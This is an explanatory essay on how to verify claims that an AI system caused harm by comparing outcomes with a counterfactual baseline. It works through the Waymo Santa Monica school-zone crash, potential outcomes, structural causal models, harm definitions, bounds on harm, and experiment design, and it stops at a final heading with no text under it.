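# Verifying claims about what would have happened without an AI system

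## What it means to compare an AI's effect with what would otherwise have happened

A claim that an AI system harmed or helped someone compares what happened with the system in use to what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, called the counterfactual baseline, so investigators have to reconstruct it from the experience of people who had no contact with the system, from an experiment, or from a model. This is harder when other people would have influenced the outcome, because someone then has to predict what those people would have done.

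A dispute over a crash in Santa Monica, California, depends on such a prediction. On 23 January 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school during the morning drop-off. According to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl had climbed out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet from the end of a 15 mph one. She had minor injuries. Waymo says in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicts a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. By that comparison, the AI made the collision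 less severe.

The car-safety specialist Philip Koopman rejected the comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argued that a careful and competent driver sees children and double-parked cars outside a school and adjusts before anyone steps out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he added that such a driver might have taken a different route altogether. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), raised much the same point when it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

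Waymo's post did not name the model, but Koopman takes it to be something like NIEON, an imaginary driver who is non-impaired and has "eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software against this driver. If Koopman is right, the benchmark is demanding in one respect. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human population drives like NIEON, since every real driver looks away from the road at times. Their procedure also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and credits the imaginary driver with whichever ends best. But they use NIEON to judge responses to another road user's surprising action. Koopman objects that this leaves out whatever the driver should have done before the surprise.

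Waymo's own figure gives a rough idea of how much the omission matters. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount for every foot travelled. A driver who slows from 17 to 14 mph before contact has reduced the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. A driver with the same reactions and brakes who approached at 9 mph would have needed to reduce it by only 81, and so would have stopped short of the girl, provided she stepped out at the same distance ahead.

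Another comparison is with what would have happened if there had been no taxi. The car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Without Waymo, that passenger would have travelled some other way, and perhaps no vehicle would have been passing when the girl ran out.

People can therefore disagree about the number for two reasons. First, they can disagree about which world to compare with, such as the same street with an attentive human driver, a cautious one, or no car. Data cannot settle this, because the choice depends on which question they want to answer. Second, even if they agree to compare with, say, an ordinary local driver, they can make different predictions about what that driver would have done. Evidence can count for or against those predictions.

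### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. A unit is whatever receives the action and has an outcome, such as a patient, a user, a city or a whole society. The action is 1 if the unit gets the AI (or the drug, or the policy) and 0 if it gets the baseline. Each unit has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome it would have with the AI, and Y(0) is the outcome the same unit would have, at the same time, without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). In Santa Monica, with Y as the speed of impact in miles per hour, Waymo claims that Y(1) was just under 6 and Y(0) about 14, an effect of roughly −8.

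The 6 describes something that happened, while the 14 comes from a model. Any unit either gets the action or does not, so we can observe at most one of its potential outcomes. The effect on that unit is the difference between the two outcomes, so we can never measure it directly. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Better instruments do not solve it. A faster camera on the taxi could have measured Y(1) to a decimal place, but Y(0) would still have come from a model.

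Researchers can study many units instead of one. Suppose four patients have a disease, and an all-seeing observer could write down both potential outcomes for each, with and without a drug, using 1 for recovery and 0 for death. A trial then picks two of the four at random to receive the drug.

| Patient | Y(1), with the drug | Y(0), without it | Effect | The draw gives | The trial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
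| Ana | 1 | 0 | +1 | drug | recovery |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | drug | recovery |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | −1 | no drug | recovery |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | +1 | no drug | death |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | | |

The researchers see only the last two columns. In this draw both treated patients recover and one of the two untreated patients does, so they estimate an effect of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is too high. Of the six ways to pick two patients out of four for treatment, three give an estimate of 0.5 and three give 0. The average over all six is 0.25, which is the average effect in the table. The two averages match because a random draw doesn't depend on who would benefit. Every patient's Y(1) has the same chance of entering the treated group's average, and every Y(0) has the same chance of entering the untreated group's. With thousands of patients instead of four, the estimate from a single draw would usually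 be close to the average effect.

The drug would kill Carla, but no trial, however large, can reveal this. In the draw above she recovers without the drug, so the researchers have no reason to single her out. Had she been given it, they would have recorded a death that looked the same as the death of someone the disease would have killed anyway. "She died and would otherwise have lived" is a joint claim about both potential outcomes of the same person, and researchers observe only one outcome per person. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) motivates its definition of harm with two treatments that have identical recovery rates, only one of which kills patients who would have survived untreated.

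### Structural causal models and the three levels of question

Joint claims call for an account of how outcomes come about, over and above a record of which outcomes occurred. A structural causal model is such an account. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has four parts:

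- background variables, which stand for everything that influences the situation from outside the model;
- the variables inside the model, such as a treatment and a recovery;
- one function for each inside variable, which computes its value from other inside variables and from background factors;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables. Once those have values, the functions determine the rest. To represent an action, the modeller replaces the function that normally sets a variable with the chosen value, written do(X = x).

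One of their examples, a clinic with two treatments, is small enough to work out by hand. The only background variable is the patient's age, scaled so that it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the cut-off is lower by a fixed amount, taken here to be 0.1, so patients recover only if their age is below 0.3. Treatment 0 is then never worse for any patient and is better for some.

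Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. In the clinic example, the answer is different at each level.

- Seeing, written P(y | x): of the patients who in fact got treatment x, what share recovered? For treatment 1 it is 37.5%, the patients below 0.3 out of those below 0.8. For treatment 0 it is nil, because the doctors reserve it for patients too old to recover on either. Anyone going by the clinic's records would pick the wrong treatment.
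- Doing, written P(y | do(x)): what share would recover if everybody got treatment x? Now it is 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0. A randomized trial estimates these figures.
- Imagining, written P(Y(x) = y | x′, y′): given that a patient got treatment x′ and had outcome y′, how probable is outcome y had the treatment been x? Consider a patient who got treatment 1 and did not recover. Her age must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If it lies between 0.3 and 0.4 she would have recovered on treatment 0, and the chance of that is one in five.

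The last calculation follows a fixed pattern, which is to use what happened to narrow down the background factors, change the action, and run the functions again with those factors unchanged. Keeping the background fixed makes the answer apply to this patient rather than to patients in general. The answer of one in five depended on knowing the functions, in this case the age cut-offs, and could not have been calculated from a trial's recovery rates of 30% and 40% alone.

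Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with a car. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is a question about doing, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a question about imagining. Waymo's statement about 23 January is of the second kind. A claim that robotaxis would have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads would be about doing, and much easier to check.

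### Harm as a comparison

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition. An action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. It benefits her if she would have been worse off. Read literally, this always compares the action with doing nothing. They relax that, and compare it with a default action that suits the question: a placebo when the question is whether a medicine did harm, or standard clinical practice when it is whether a doctor's negligent decision did. For outcomes that take separate values, their formula for the harm of an action, once the outcome is in, reads:

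h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, with the sum running over y\*

Here h is the amount of harm, a is what the agent did, x is the circumstances that the action could not affect, y is what then happened, and M is the structural causal model. The default action is ā, Y(ā) is the outcome it would have led to, and y\* is one possible value of that outcome. The term that begins with P is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given everything that did happen and assuming M is right. U is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The difference between the two utilities is how much better off she would have been under the default, and the "max" sets that difference to zero if she would have been worse off. Σ adds this up over every possible y\*. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Before the agent acts, averaging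 h over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that only maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility, so that harm counts for more than benefit.

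We can apply the formula to the Santa Monica crash. Let the girl's utility be minus the impact speed in mph, so that the actual outcome scores about −6, and let the default be an ordinary local driver at the wheel. If that driver would have hit her at 14 mph, the harm is zero and the benefit is 8. If the driver would have slowed early and stopped in time, the harm is 6 and the benefit is zero. If M gives each possibility a probability of one half, the harm is 3 and the benefit is 4, so the taxi does slightly more good than harm. If more than four in seven drivers would have stopped in time, the harm exceeds the benefit. The comparison therefore depends on a prediction about human drivers, even when the facts about the taxi stay the same.

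Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set the baseline differently, using a default utility, a level of well-being treated as normal for the situation. Roughly, an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome below that level and some alternative event would have led to a better one. In one example, Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Handing over control takes ten seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the vehicle and avoided injury. Whether he is right depends on what he in particular would have managed in a few seconds.

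In another of their cases, a hospital's AI misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Both sides accept that a human would probably have caught it, but they disagree about what to compare the death with. The family compares it with a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues regard it as a merit of their definition that it shows the disagreement to be about the choice of default. That seems right, although the definition doesn't settle which default to use.

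The simple comparison also goes wrong when something else was about to cause the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when rebels were about to attack it and cause the same loss of life. By the simple comparison, the bombing did no harm, which hardly anyone will accept. They propose a definition of causation that lets the analyst change the drone's action while holding some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the rebels never attacked. Richens and colleagues also think that a formal causal analysis resolves such cases, and they give a more elaborate measure for them. The same problem arises when a company whose product did damage argues that a competitor would have sold the same thing a month later.

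### Where a safety proof needs a baseline

Some researchers hope to rule out harm in advance, by proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give an AI system a safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, and weaker ones bound the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle's other parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of people nearby, and the specification would be a ranked book of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give comparable assurance, since testers may fail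 to find the dangerous case. They also anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough.

Some specifications need no baseline. "The car stays below 15 mph beside a school" concerns only what the car does, whereas "the car harms nobody" also depends on what would otherwise have happened. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain counterfactual questions, and in an appendix they sketch a definition of harm along the lines of Beckers and colleagues, with a default utility and an alternative event that would have turned out better. Somebody has to choose the default utility and write it into the model. The outcome of the alternative event has to come from the world model, which must simulate people if the alternative is a human driver, a doctor or a rival firm.

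This comparison requires more than a world model that forecasts consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what comes next. That is enough to predict what an action would lead to. But it doesn't specify how the outcome under one action relates to the outcome under another for the same child on the same morning, unless the state already includes every chance factor that matters. Their appendix therefore defines harm using a causal model, with background variables and an equation for every other variable.

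## What outcome statistics leave undetermined about harm

Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

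Both treatments have a survival rate of 0.8. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients. The disease runs its usual course in the other 40%, and half of them survive, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under treatment 2, the 80% of patients without the allergy survive.

Calculating the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated requires a structural causal model. Richens and colleagues use one with three background factors. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they would survive the disease untreated. Independently, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, so she would have died anyway, and the harm is 0. A patient on treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, even if she is robust. Since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, treatment 2 kills 10% of all patients when they would have lived untreated. It offsets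 these deaths by saving 40% of all patients from dying of the disease, compared with 30% for treatment 1.

The figure of 0.1 depends on robustness and the allergy being independent. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only robust patients had it, the figure would be 0.2. The survival rates would be 50% and 80% in all three cases.

### Why a larger trial does not help

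For any treatment with these survival rates, each patient belongs to one of four types. One type is patients whom the treatment kills but who would have lived without it, and h is their share of all patients.

| Type of patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | lives | lives | 0.5 − h |
| Saved by the treatment | dies | lives | 0.3 + h |
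| Killed by the treatment | lives | dies | h |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0.2 − h |

A randomized trial that records survival can estimate the share of patients who live with treatment and the share who live without it, but not h, the share who would live without treatment and die with it. The share who live without treatment is (0.5 − h) + h = 0.5, and the share who live with it is (0.5 − h) + (0.3 + h) = 0.8. Because h cancels out of both sums, a larger trial would estimate the two shares more precisely but still not determine h.

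The survival rates do limit h, because no share can be negative. The share in the last row would be negative if h exceeded 0.2, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. In general, the harm cannot exceed either the share who do badly with the treatment or the share who would do well without it. Richens and colleagues suggest using this upper bound in place of the harm when the causal model is unknown.

Suppose a million people use an AI system and about 800,000 do well, when 500,000 would have done well without it. A good trial can establish that net gain of 300,000, but the number of people the system harmed could still be anything from 0 to 200,000. For a single user who did badly, the probability that he would have done well without the system could be anything from 0 to 100%.

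The bounds are more useful when bad outcomes are rare. If one user in 10,000 does badly, the system can have harmed at most one in 10,000. The lower bound can also rise above zero. If 40% of users do well with the system and 50% would do well without it, the system must have harmed at least 10% of users. Outcome rates can therefore prove that a system did harm, but they can rule harm out only in extreme cases, such as when no user does badly.

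All of this assumes that a user's outcome depends only on whether that user has the system. If the system also changes prices or other people's behavior, outcomes in a trial's untreated group may differ from what they would have been without the system, so even the 50% is in doubt.

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) offers another interpretation of the bounds for anyone who distrusts claims about two outcomes for the same person. An ideal doctor would withhold treatment 2 from exactly those patients it would kill, so the survival rate would be higher by h than if everyone were treated. The upper bound of 0.2 is therefore the most that any doctor's judgement could add to the survival rate from treating everyone.

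A simulator produces a single figure for h, but a good match with trial data is no reason to believe that figure. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) constructs two models of the same patients that produce identical tables of states and outcomes for each treatment but different amounts of harm. In both models, each patient enters one of three equally likely health states after treatment A or B, and half of the patients in each state have a bad outcome. In the first model, a single trait decides a patient's outcome whatever state she is in, so switching her treatment makes no difference and the harm is 0. In the second, switching the treatment always moves her to a different state, and no patient has the same outcome in all three states. Treatment A then harms a third of the patients, compared with B.

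Data on the intermediate states help a little. The outcome rates alone allow a harm of up to one half. This upper bound falls to a third if the treatment acts only through the health state and the chance factors before and after that state are independent. Qi and Xiong show that the bound rises back towards one half as those assumptions fail. They also warn that an upper bound is the worst case compatible with the data, not evidence that so much harm occurred.

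### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

The easiest way to get a single number is to assume that h is zero, which statisticians call monotonicity. Mueller and Pearl (2022) explain in *Personalized Decision Making* that the share of people who benefit is then equal to the average effect, which is 0.3 for both treatments. But in a dispute about whether a treatment does harm, this assumes the answer. The assumption is true of treatment 1, and a pharmacologist who knew how that drug works could defend it. Nobody could defend it from the survival rates, because they are the same for treatment 2, where the assumption is false.

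Data can sometimes refute the assumption that a treatment harms nobody. If the assumption is true, survival is highest when everybody gets the treatment and lowest when nobody does. The survival rate among patients who choose for themselves must then lie between the untreated and treated rates in the trial, here 50% and 80%. A rate of 85% would prove that the treatment kills some people who would have lived without it, while a rate of 70% would not settle whether it does.

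*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes a weaker assumption that Mueller and Pearl have also proposed: at most a small share ε of people suffers harm. In the example, any ε below 0.2 becomes the new upper bound, so the bound only repeats what the analyst assumed.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, assume instead that the treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovery. Their models allow outcomes to depend partly on luck even after all the background factors are fixed, so some patients can still count as harmed under this assumption. Suppose a pill does nothing and each patient has an even chance of recovery. In these models, whether a patient recovers with the pill is independent of whether they would recover without it, so a quarter of the patients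 fail to recover with the pill but would have recovered without it.

A no-harm assumption also appears in work on AI systems that advise doctors. Hospitals can rarely run a new trial each time a developer updates a model. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use the trial of an older model to bound the average outcome under a new one. They run the new model on the old trial's patients and assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that doctors follow a more accurate model more closely, which helps patients when its prediction is right and hurts them when it is wrong.

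Zhang and colleagues' test of the main assumption needs a trial that included two models. Researchers pick out the patients for whom one model was right and the other was wrong. If these patients did worse on average with the model that was right, the assumption is false. Zhang and colleagues note that passing the test doesn't make the assumption true. The test compares averages, but the assumption covers every individual. The assumption may also fail for a future model even if it held for the earlier ones.

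### Adding records of what people chose

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how to narrow the bounds without assuming that harm is absent. The method combines a trial with observational records, which show what people chose when they were free to choose and how they fared. These records are useful because people who choose a treatment differ from people who refuse it, which is also why researchers usually distrust them.

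Suppose allergic patients sense the danger of treatment 2 and avoid it. The records would show 80% of patients taking it, all of whom live, and 20% refusing it, half of whom live. In the trial, 20% of the people who get treatment 2 die. Patients who would choose it all survive it, so the deaths must all be among those who would refuse it. Refusers are also 20% of patients, so every refuser would die if treated. Half of them live without treatment, so the harm is exactly 0.1 (half of 20%). This calculation doesn't depend on the independence assumption. If patients had instead chosen by tossing a coin, the records would have added nothing, and the bounds would still be 0 and 0.2.

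Mueller and Pearl give an example in which trial results cannot be used to distinguish men from women. In both groups, 49% survive with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each group take the drug.

When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, both among those who take the drug and among those who refuse it. When every man gets the drug, only 49% survive. Giving it to everyone must therefore kill at least 21% of men, all of whom would have refused it. It cannot kill more than that, because only 21% of men would survive if none of them got it.

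Among the women, 70% choose the drug and 27% of them survive, while 30% refuse it and 70% of them survive. The surviving refusers make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all women, which is also the share who would survive if no woman took the drug, so every woman who can survive without it is a refuser. If all women took the drug, 49% would survive. The women who choose it contribute 19 percentage points of that, and the refusers contribute the other 30. Since refusers are 30% of all women, all of them would survive with the drug. The drug therefore harms no woman, because every woman who would survive without it would also survive with it.

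Mueller and Pearl chose these numbers so that the bounds would shrink to a point, which will seldom happen with real data. The method also requires that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that a person who chooses the drug fares just as she would if a trial had assigned it to her. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinicians rarely rely on this, because taking part in a study changes what patients expect and because trials recruit by strict health criteria. The problem is probably worse for many AI products, because someone who seeks out a chatbot for advice may use it quite differently from someone a researcher tells to use it.

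Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. Watson and Beckers combine the same trial figures, 49% and 21%, with less informative records, in which 40% of those who take the drug survive and 47% of those who refuse it do. They then apply a rule similar to Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm, which allows treatment only if the share of people who benefit is more than three times the share harmed. Since the share who benefit exceeds the share harmed by 0.28, the share harmed must be below 0.14.

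| What the analyst relies on | Bounds on the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | undecided |
| Trial and records | 0 to 0.16 | undecided |
| Trial and records, and the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0 to 0.115 | treat |
| Trial and records, and the drug harms nobody | 0 | treat |

The records are almost enough to answer the question, but an answer also requires an assumption about individual patients. For treatment 2, the same rule would require a harm below 0.15, and the survival rates don't determine whether that holds either.

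### Choosing the next experiment

If the bounds are too wide, researchers can collect more data, but only some data will help. Repeating the trial of treatment 2 would not narrow the bounds. Repeating it with an allergy test beforehand, if one existed, would show exactly how often the treatment does harm. Among allergic patients, half would live without treatment and none with it, so the treatment harms exactly half of that group. Nobody else dies on the treatment, so it harms none of the other patients. Since 20% of patients are allergic, the overall probability of harm is again 0.1.

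Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, give a method for choosing which experiment to run. For each possible experiment, they calculate how wide the bounds on the causal effect could still be after the least helpful result. They call the guaranteed reduction in width the experiment's epistemic potency. The potency is zero if existing data determine the experiment's result.

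In one small example, researchers have only records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a treatment. 20% took it and did well, 10% took it and did badly, 30% went without and did well, and 40% went without and did badly. From these records, the share who would do well only with the treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. An experiment that gives the treatment to a random sample is guaranteed to narrow this range to at most 50 percentage points, and so is one that withholds it from a random sample. Doing both guarantees a range of at most 40 points.

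Finding the best set of experiments for a given budget is computationally hard in general. Maringgele and Etesami therefore use two quick checks on the causal diagram to discard experiments that cannot help, which removes 50 to 88% of individual candidate experiments on average. Their method needs a correct diagram and variables that take a limited number of values. For social effects of AI, researchers would often disagree about the diagram.

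Maringgele and Etesami try the method on US health survey data from 5,833 people, asking how physical activity affects the chance of avoiding diabetes. The records alone put the average effect between −0.445 and 0.419, a width of 0.864. Making a random sample of people active would guarantee a reduction of 0.50 in that width. Knowing the share of people in whom activity causes diabetes would guarantee a reduction of 0.44, at half the cost in the example. But an ordinary trial cannot measure that share, because it depends on what would happen to the same person both with and without activity. Maringgele and Etesami include it because their method compares structural assumptions and experiments on the same terms. If an analyst assumes that activity never causes diabetes, the bounds become 0.074 and 0.419, so the average effect must be beneficial under that assumption.

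That is reasonable for exercise, where the assumption has some independent support. In a harm judgement about an AI system, the no-harm assumption will nearly always look easier than running a trial, but that assumption is what is in dispute. An analyst using this method for such a judgement should leave the no-harm assumption off the list.

Less familiar experiments that sample directly from some counterfactual distributions may also help. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) derives new bounds for this setting. In the paper's simulations, such data tightened the bounds on quantities that remain unidentified.

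### Bounding the harm from decision support

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) bounds the harm from AI systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, from which the expert must choose. These shortlists can raise experts' average accuracy, but they do harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list.

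This can happen in two ways. The list may omit the right answer, in which case the expert is bound to fail, or it may include the right answer but the expert picks a wrong one that she would not have picked on her own. Only the omissions are easy to count. Researchers can collect experts' unaided answers, generate the lists, and count how often an expert's correct answer is missing from the list. No expert has to use the system for this, so researchers can do it before deployment.

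For the other cases, Straitouri and colleagues need an assumption, and they offer two.

- Counterfactual monotonicity: if an expert would find the right answer in a longer list, the same expert would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. The omissions are then the only source of harm, so the harm is identified. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it concerns what one expert would do with two different lists.
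- Interventional monotonicity: for any given case, experts succeed at least as often with a shorter list that contains the right answer as with a longer one. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different experts. It allows individual experts to do worse, so it yields only bounds.

Under interventional monotonicity, the lower bound on harm is the share of omissions. The upper bound adds every case where the unaided expert was wrong and the list contains the right answer. As with the two treatments, the harm cannot exceed the failures with the system, and on these cases experts fail no more often with the system than without it.

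These bounds can be very far apart. On one set of noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, experts simulated from people's real answers were right 77.1% of the time on their own. A system that always lists all 16 labels changes nothing and so does no harm, yet the upper bound on its harm is 22.9%, the experts' unaided error rate. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large.

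They also show how to keep average harm below a chosen limit, such as 1% or 5%. A threshold controls how readily the system adds labels to the list. They use a sample of cases with known answers to find thresholds that meet the limit, correcting for the size of the sample. The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

The experiments used 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and 194,407 answers that 2,751 people gave with the help of shortlists. Every system that removed any options did some harm. Harm also traded off against accuracy, and in the simulations with a 1% limit on harm, the most accurate thresholds exceeded that limit. The main results, including the harm figures, depend on counterfactual monotonicity, an assumption that nobody can check. They also come from a single set of images and treat every mistake as equally bad, which would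 not be acceptable in medicine.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends target rates for harm to exchanges with several rounds between a person and an AI. Its experiments suggest that developers can use these targets to steer the quality of people's final decisions without modelling how each person behaves or how much they trust the system.

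## Which counterfactual claims an experiment can reach

A trial that records only survival cannot show how many patients died with a treatment but would have lived without it. Researchers can sometimes settle other counterfactual claims, such as how patients who took a low dose would have fared on a high one. They can run ordinary experiments and compute the counterfactual quantity from the results, or they can design an unusual experiment that samples it directly, then count the results.

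### Computing the answer from ordinary experiments

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) works out exactly when the probability of a counterfactual claim can be computed from experimental results. It assumes that researchers have the results of every ordinary experiment, in which they set some variables and observe the others. They also have a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences and a double-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause. They do not know the functions that determine each variable's value from its causes. In the paper, a counterfactual claim is testable if its probability is the same in every causal model that fits both the diagram and the experiments.

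If a treatment has only two options, researchers can always work out how the people who refused it would have fared with it. The survival rate when everybody gets the treatment is an average over those who would choose it and those who would refuse it. A trial supplies the overall rate, and ordinary records supply the choosers' part, because the choosers really did take the treatment. What remains belongs to the refusers:

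P(Y(1) = 1 | refused) = [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1 and chose)] / P(refused)

For treatment 2, if the refusers are the patients with the allergy, this comes to (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0. With three options, such as no drug, a low dose and a high dose, the subtraction leaves only one equation for the unknown survival rates of two groups. The missing information then has to come from the diagram.

A simplified version of Shpitser and Pearl's example shows how their algorithm uses the diagram. The dose of a drug affects a patient's blood pressure, which affects whether she survives. Frailty, which nobody measures, affects the dose she chooses and her survival, but doesn't directly affect her blood pressure. The question is how many of the patients who took the low dose would have survived on the high dose.

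1. Draw the diagram once for each world in the question. Here there is the actual world, where the patient chose the low dose, and a world where somebody sets the dose to high. Both copies share the same hidden factors, because they describe the same patient.
2. Merge any two copies of a variable that must have the same value. In Shpitser and Pearl's full example the patient also takes a second drug. The first drug has no influence on one of her symptoms, so the copies of that symptom become one.
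3. Cut the result into pieces, so that variables in different pieces share no hidden cause. Blood pressure is a piece on its own. The chosen dose and survival belong together, because frailty affects both.
4. Look in each piece for a variable that would need two values at once. The piece with survival contains the low dose that the patient chose. It doesn't also need the high dose, because survival responds directly to blood pressure and not to the dose.

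There is no conflict, so each piece corresponds to an ordinary experiment. In one, researchers set the dose to high and measure blood pressure. In the other, they control blood pressure by some other means and record which dose each patient chooses and whether she survives. Suppose the high dose gives 80% of patients normal blood pressure. Suppose that, among patients who choose the low dose, 90% survive when researchers keep their blood pressure normal and 40% survive when they keep it high. Then 80% of the patients who chose the low dose would have survived on the high dose (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8).

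If the drug also has a side effect that can kill directly, the algorithm fails, because the piece with survival requires the dose to be both low, as the patient chose, and high, as the question specifies. Shpitser and Pearl prove that no other method could succeed in such a case. Whenever their algorithm fails, there are two causal models that predict the same results for every ordinary experiment but give different answers to the question.

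The claim "he did badly with the AI and would have done well without it" fails this test whenever the AI affects the outcome. The same hidden factors influence his outcome with and without the AI, so both outcomes belong to one piece, which requires him both to have the AI and not to have it.

Further assumptions can make such claims testable. The algorithm in *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* takes a causal diagram and assumptions that some effects never go in the wrong direction. Shpitser and Pearl note that every counterfactual is testable if all the functions in the model are linear. In a linear model, a treatment adds the same amount to everybody's outcome, so the average effect is also each person's effect. This cannot be true of the two treatments in the running example, because each patient either lives or dies and nobody's survival can go up by 0.3.

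### Recording one choice and imposing another

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that some experiments can combine what a person did with what she did not do, which Shpitser and Pearl had assumed was impossible. It builds on a procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described in 2015. In an ordinary trial, a coin toss assigns the treatment, so nobody learns what the patient would have chosen. But researchers can ask her to state her choice before the coin decides. They then have a record of both her natural choice and her outcome under the assigned option. Each such patient is one draw from a counterfactual distribution, written P(Y(x), X). Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions can produce draws from it.

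The limits on what is realizable come from one assumption, that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A mechanism is the physical process behind one of the functions in the causal model, such as the body's reaction to a drug. Giving a patient the drug, then an antidote, then a placebo doesn't run the mechanism twice on the same unit, because she may have developed a tolerance and is in effect a new patient. Software can be an exception, since developers can rerun it from a saved state. The assumption implies Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, that researchers can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for one person, because they would have to run that person's outcome mechanism twice.

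Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm takes as input the target distribution researchers want, the causal diagram, and a list of the interventions they can physically carry out. For each variable, in causal order, it works out which value every downstream mechanism must receive for each part of the target. If two parts require the same mechanism to receive different values, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise the researchers randomize the inputs, discard any unit for which the random draw gave the wrong value, and record the rest. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm succeeds on every distribution realizable with the listed interventions.

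*Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the work by Raghavan and Bareinboim, traces the algorithm through two targets that look almost the same.

- The target P(Y(x), X) pairs a person's natural choice with her outcome under option x. Researchers read off the choice and then feed x to the outcome mechanism. Nothing else has to go into that mechanism, so the algorithm succeeds.
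- The target P(Y(x), X, Y) also includes her outcome under her natural choice. The outcome mechanism would have to receive both x and whatever she chose, so the algorithm fails.

A judgement of harm, such as "she chose the treatment, died, and would have lived without it", involves her choice, its actual result, and the result of the alternative.

Researchers who can intervene separately on every arrow in the diagram can use a shortcut to check whether the target is realizable. They list every variable the target depends on, along with the world in which they need that variable's value. The target is realizable if and only if no variable appears on the list in two different worlds.

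### Editing what a speeding camera shows

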